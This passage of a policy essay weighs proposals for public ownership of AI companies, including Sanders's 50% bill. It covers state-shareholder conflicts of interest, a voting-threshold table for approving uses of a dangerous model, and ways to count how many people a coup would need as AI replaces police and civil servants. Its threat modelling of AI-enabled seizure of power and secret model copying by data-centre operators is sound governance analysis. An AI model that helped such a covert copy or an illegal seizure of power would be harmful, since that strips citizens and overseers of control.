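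The Trump administration has considered several versions. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the president had proposed a direct government stake in AI companies but had not said how large it would be or how the government would use it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly supported a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Vice President JD Vance said that Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to giving away cash (Tom's Hardware, *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*).

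Bessent's version would be the hardest to cancel, because the government would have to take property from millions of families. But it might not spread control of the companies very far, because most small investors hold shares through index funds, and a few large firms such as BlackRock and Vanguard cast many of the votes. Families could also sell their shares when the child grew up. Limits on selling would keep ownership widespread but give owners less freedom to use their property.

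### When the state is the shareholder

Public ownership could concentrate power further. A government already has police, an army and the power to tax. With half the votes in every major AI company, it could also influence what the most capable systems do and whom they serve. This matters because a head of government is one of the people Davidson and colleagues worry about most. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a critique of Sanders's bill, points out that a single commission would cast all the fund's votes and that the bill would override companies' own rules on issuing shares.

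Under the bill, no more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, none could own shares in an AI company, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. They would also have to publish their votes. But the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would draw up all the lists from which the president chose commissioners. If one party controlled Congress and the presidency, its leaders would have a lot of influence over every seat, including those for independents or members of the other party.

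Protection against dismissal may also fail in practice. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several independent commissions despite similar legal protections, and the Supreme Court let some of those dismissals take effect while the lawsuits continued.

A government that owns AI companies also has to regulate them, and strict rules could cost it money. Under Sanders's bill, the payout would be a percentage of the fund's market value. If a new safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10%, the amount available to Congress would fall from $350 billion to $315 billion, or by about $100 per person. To protect the commission from this pressure, the bill would let the fund's representatives put public safety before profit. It does less to protect Congress, which would write the safety laws and spend the money.

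The United States had this problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained that the commission usually put promotion ahead of safety. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

More systematic evidence comes from *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), in which Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke pollution and drinking water laws more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. Most of these were local services, where a fine would fall on taxpayers. A large AI company with half its shares in private hands would be different, but the result is still a good reason to keep the public body that owns the other shares separate from the safety regulator.

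Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to help dictators stay in power once their governments controlled the income. This raises another concern, because a public AI fund would also give a government income that didn't depend on its citizens' work. At first the effect would be small, since $350 billion is about 7% of the $5.2 trillion that the federal government collected in 2025. If the fund became ten times as large while other taxes shrank, the government would be much more like an oil state.

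Private ownership has this problem too. If AI replaced most workers, any government would depend largely on taxes from AI companies, which could then threaten to move or stop paying. Private owners also lobby regulators. The case against a public fund is therefore strongest if one office controls both the shares and the rules, and weaker if the fund holds non-voting shares or divides its votes among bodies the president cannot control.

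A shareholder with half of every leading company would lose little if one of them overtook another, so it could ask all of them to slow down together. Only a common owner could offer this safety benefit. Sanders's bill might prevent it, because the bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate how competing companies behave, a rule meant to protect customers from higher prices. An exception for safety testing would let the fund reduce the pressure on companies to race, but it would also give the commission more power over the industry.

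### One holder of power or many

Dividing power among more people is safer only under some rules for how it is used. If many people can each use a dangerous capability alone, one reckless or mistaken person can be enough to cause a disaster. If many people have to agree before anyone can act, one reckless person can do much less.

In a hypothetical group of seven institutions, each has a 20% chance of supporting a harmful order, such as using AI against political opponents, and a 20% chance of opposing a useful one, such as releasing a safe medical model. If they decide independently, the chance that either order is approved depends heavily on how many institutions have to agree.

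| Who can give the order? | Chance that a harmful order goes ahead | Chance that a useful order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One institution decides for everyone | 20% | 20% |
| Any one of the seven can act alone | 79% | Almost 0% |
| Four of the seven must agree | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Five of the seven must agree | 0.5% | 15% |
| All seven must agree | Almost 0% | 79% |

Giving each institution its own copy of a dangerous model would let any of them act alone, which is the worst arrangement for preventing harm. Giving them votes over a single, well-guarded model would be much safer than trusting one institution with it, as long as none could veto everything. People who fear misuse and people who fear tyranny could therefore both support keeping the model in a few places while giving many people a say in its use.

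This works only if the institutions are independent. If one party or company chose all seven, they might all support the same harmful order, and the real risk would be close to the 20% for a single institution. The calculation also holds only if nobody can ignore the vote. Whoever runs the data centre might be able to copy the model or use it in secret, so the institutions would also need their own inspectors and some technical means to prevent both.

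A committee that needs five votes may respond too slowly to an emergency such as an attack. One answer is to let a single institution stop a system quickly but require several to start it or change its aims. Stopping the system could still do harm, because hospitals or power grids might depend on it by then.

Income plays a useful but smaller part in this. People who can't afford to lose their jobs or benefits are easier to intimidate, so a secure payment could help an official refuse an illegal order or a journalist report one. It would help most if they still had jobs that mattered. A large dividend paid to people with no votes, no property and no useful work would make them comfortable but dependent on whoever paid it.

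### Counting who could refuse

Sharing AI income would also spread power if recipients could get their payments restored after a hostile payer cut them off. This would probably require a fund with its own legal identity, a right for recipients to sue, trustees whom the payer could not dismiss, and a payment formula that legislators could not change in an ordinary budget. Payments should also not rise and fall with AI share prices, because recipients would then have a reason to oppose costly safety rules.

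There are more than 100 sovereign wealth funds in 67 countries, according to Sanders's bill. Researchers could use them to study how well these protections work, by comparing what happened when governments ran short of money and were tempted to take it from a fund or cut the payments. If constitutional protection and independent trustees made no difference, the form of ownership would matter less than whether citizens could remove the government.

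The risk that a government will be lenient with companies it partly owns is easier to study, because the US government already owns shares in several technology companies. Researchers could compare these companies' inspections, fines and export licences before and after the government bought its shares, and with those of similar companies it did not invest in. More lenient treatment after the purchase would be strong evidence for keeping public AI shares non-voting or out of the government's hands. Equal treatment would weaken the objection to state ownership, though a 50% stake might still create more pressure to be lenient than a small one.

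Researchers can also test the intelligence curse as AI spreads. If it is right, governments that get more of their income from AI companies and less from wages should gradually spend less on education and become less responsive to voters. Ireland might provide early evidence, since a few American technology and drug companies already pay a large part of its corporation tax. But Ireland still needs its workers, so it would be only mildly reassuring if its education spending and responsiveness to voters didn't decline.

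To track the risk of a coup, governments could count how many people would have to cooperate in specific abuses of power, such as arresting judges, cancelling an election or cutting off payments to a region. They could repeat the count each time AI took over part of the work of the police, the army or the civil service. Independent testers could check whether the AI systems refused illegal orders, even from the head of government. If the number of people needed fell from thousands to a handful while the dividend grew, citizens would be losing power even as they got richer.
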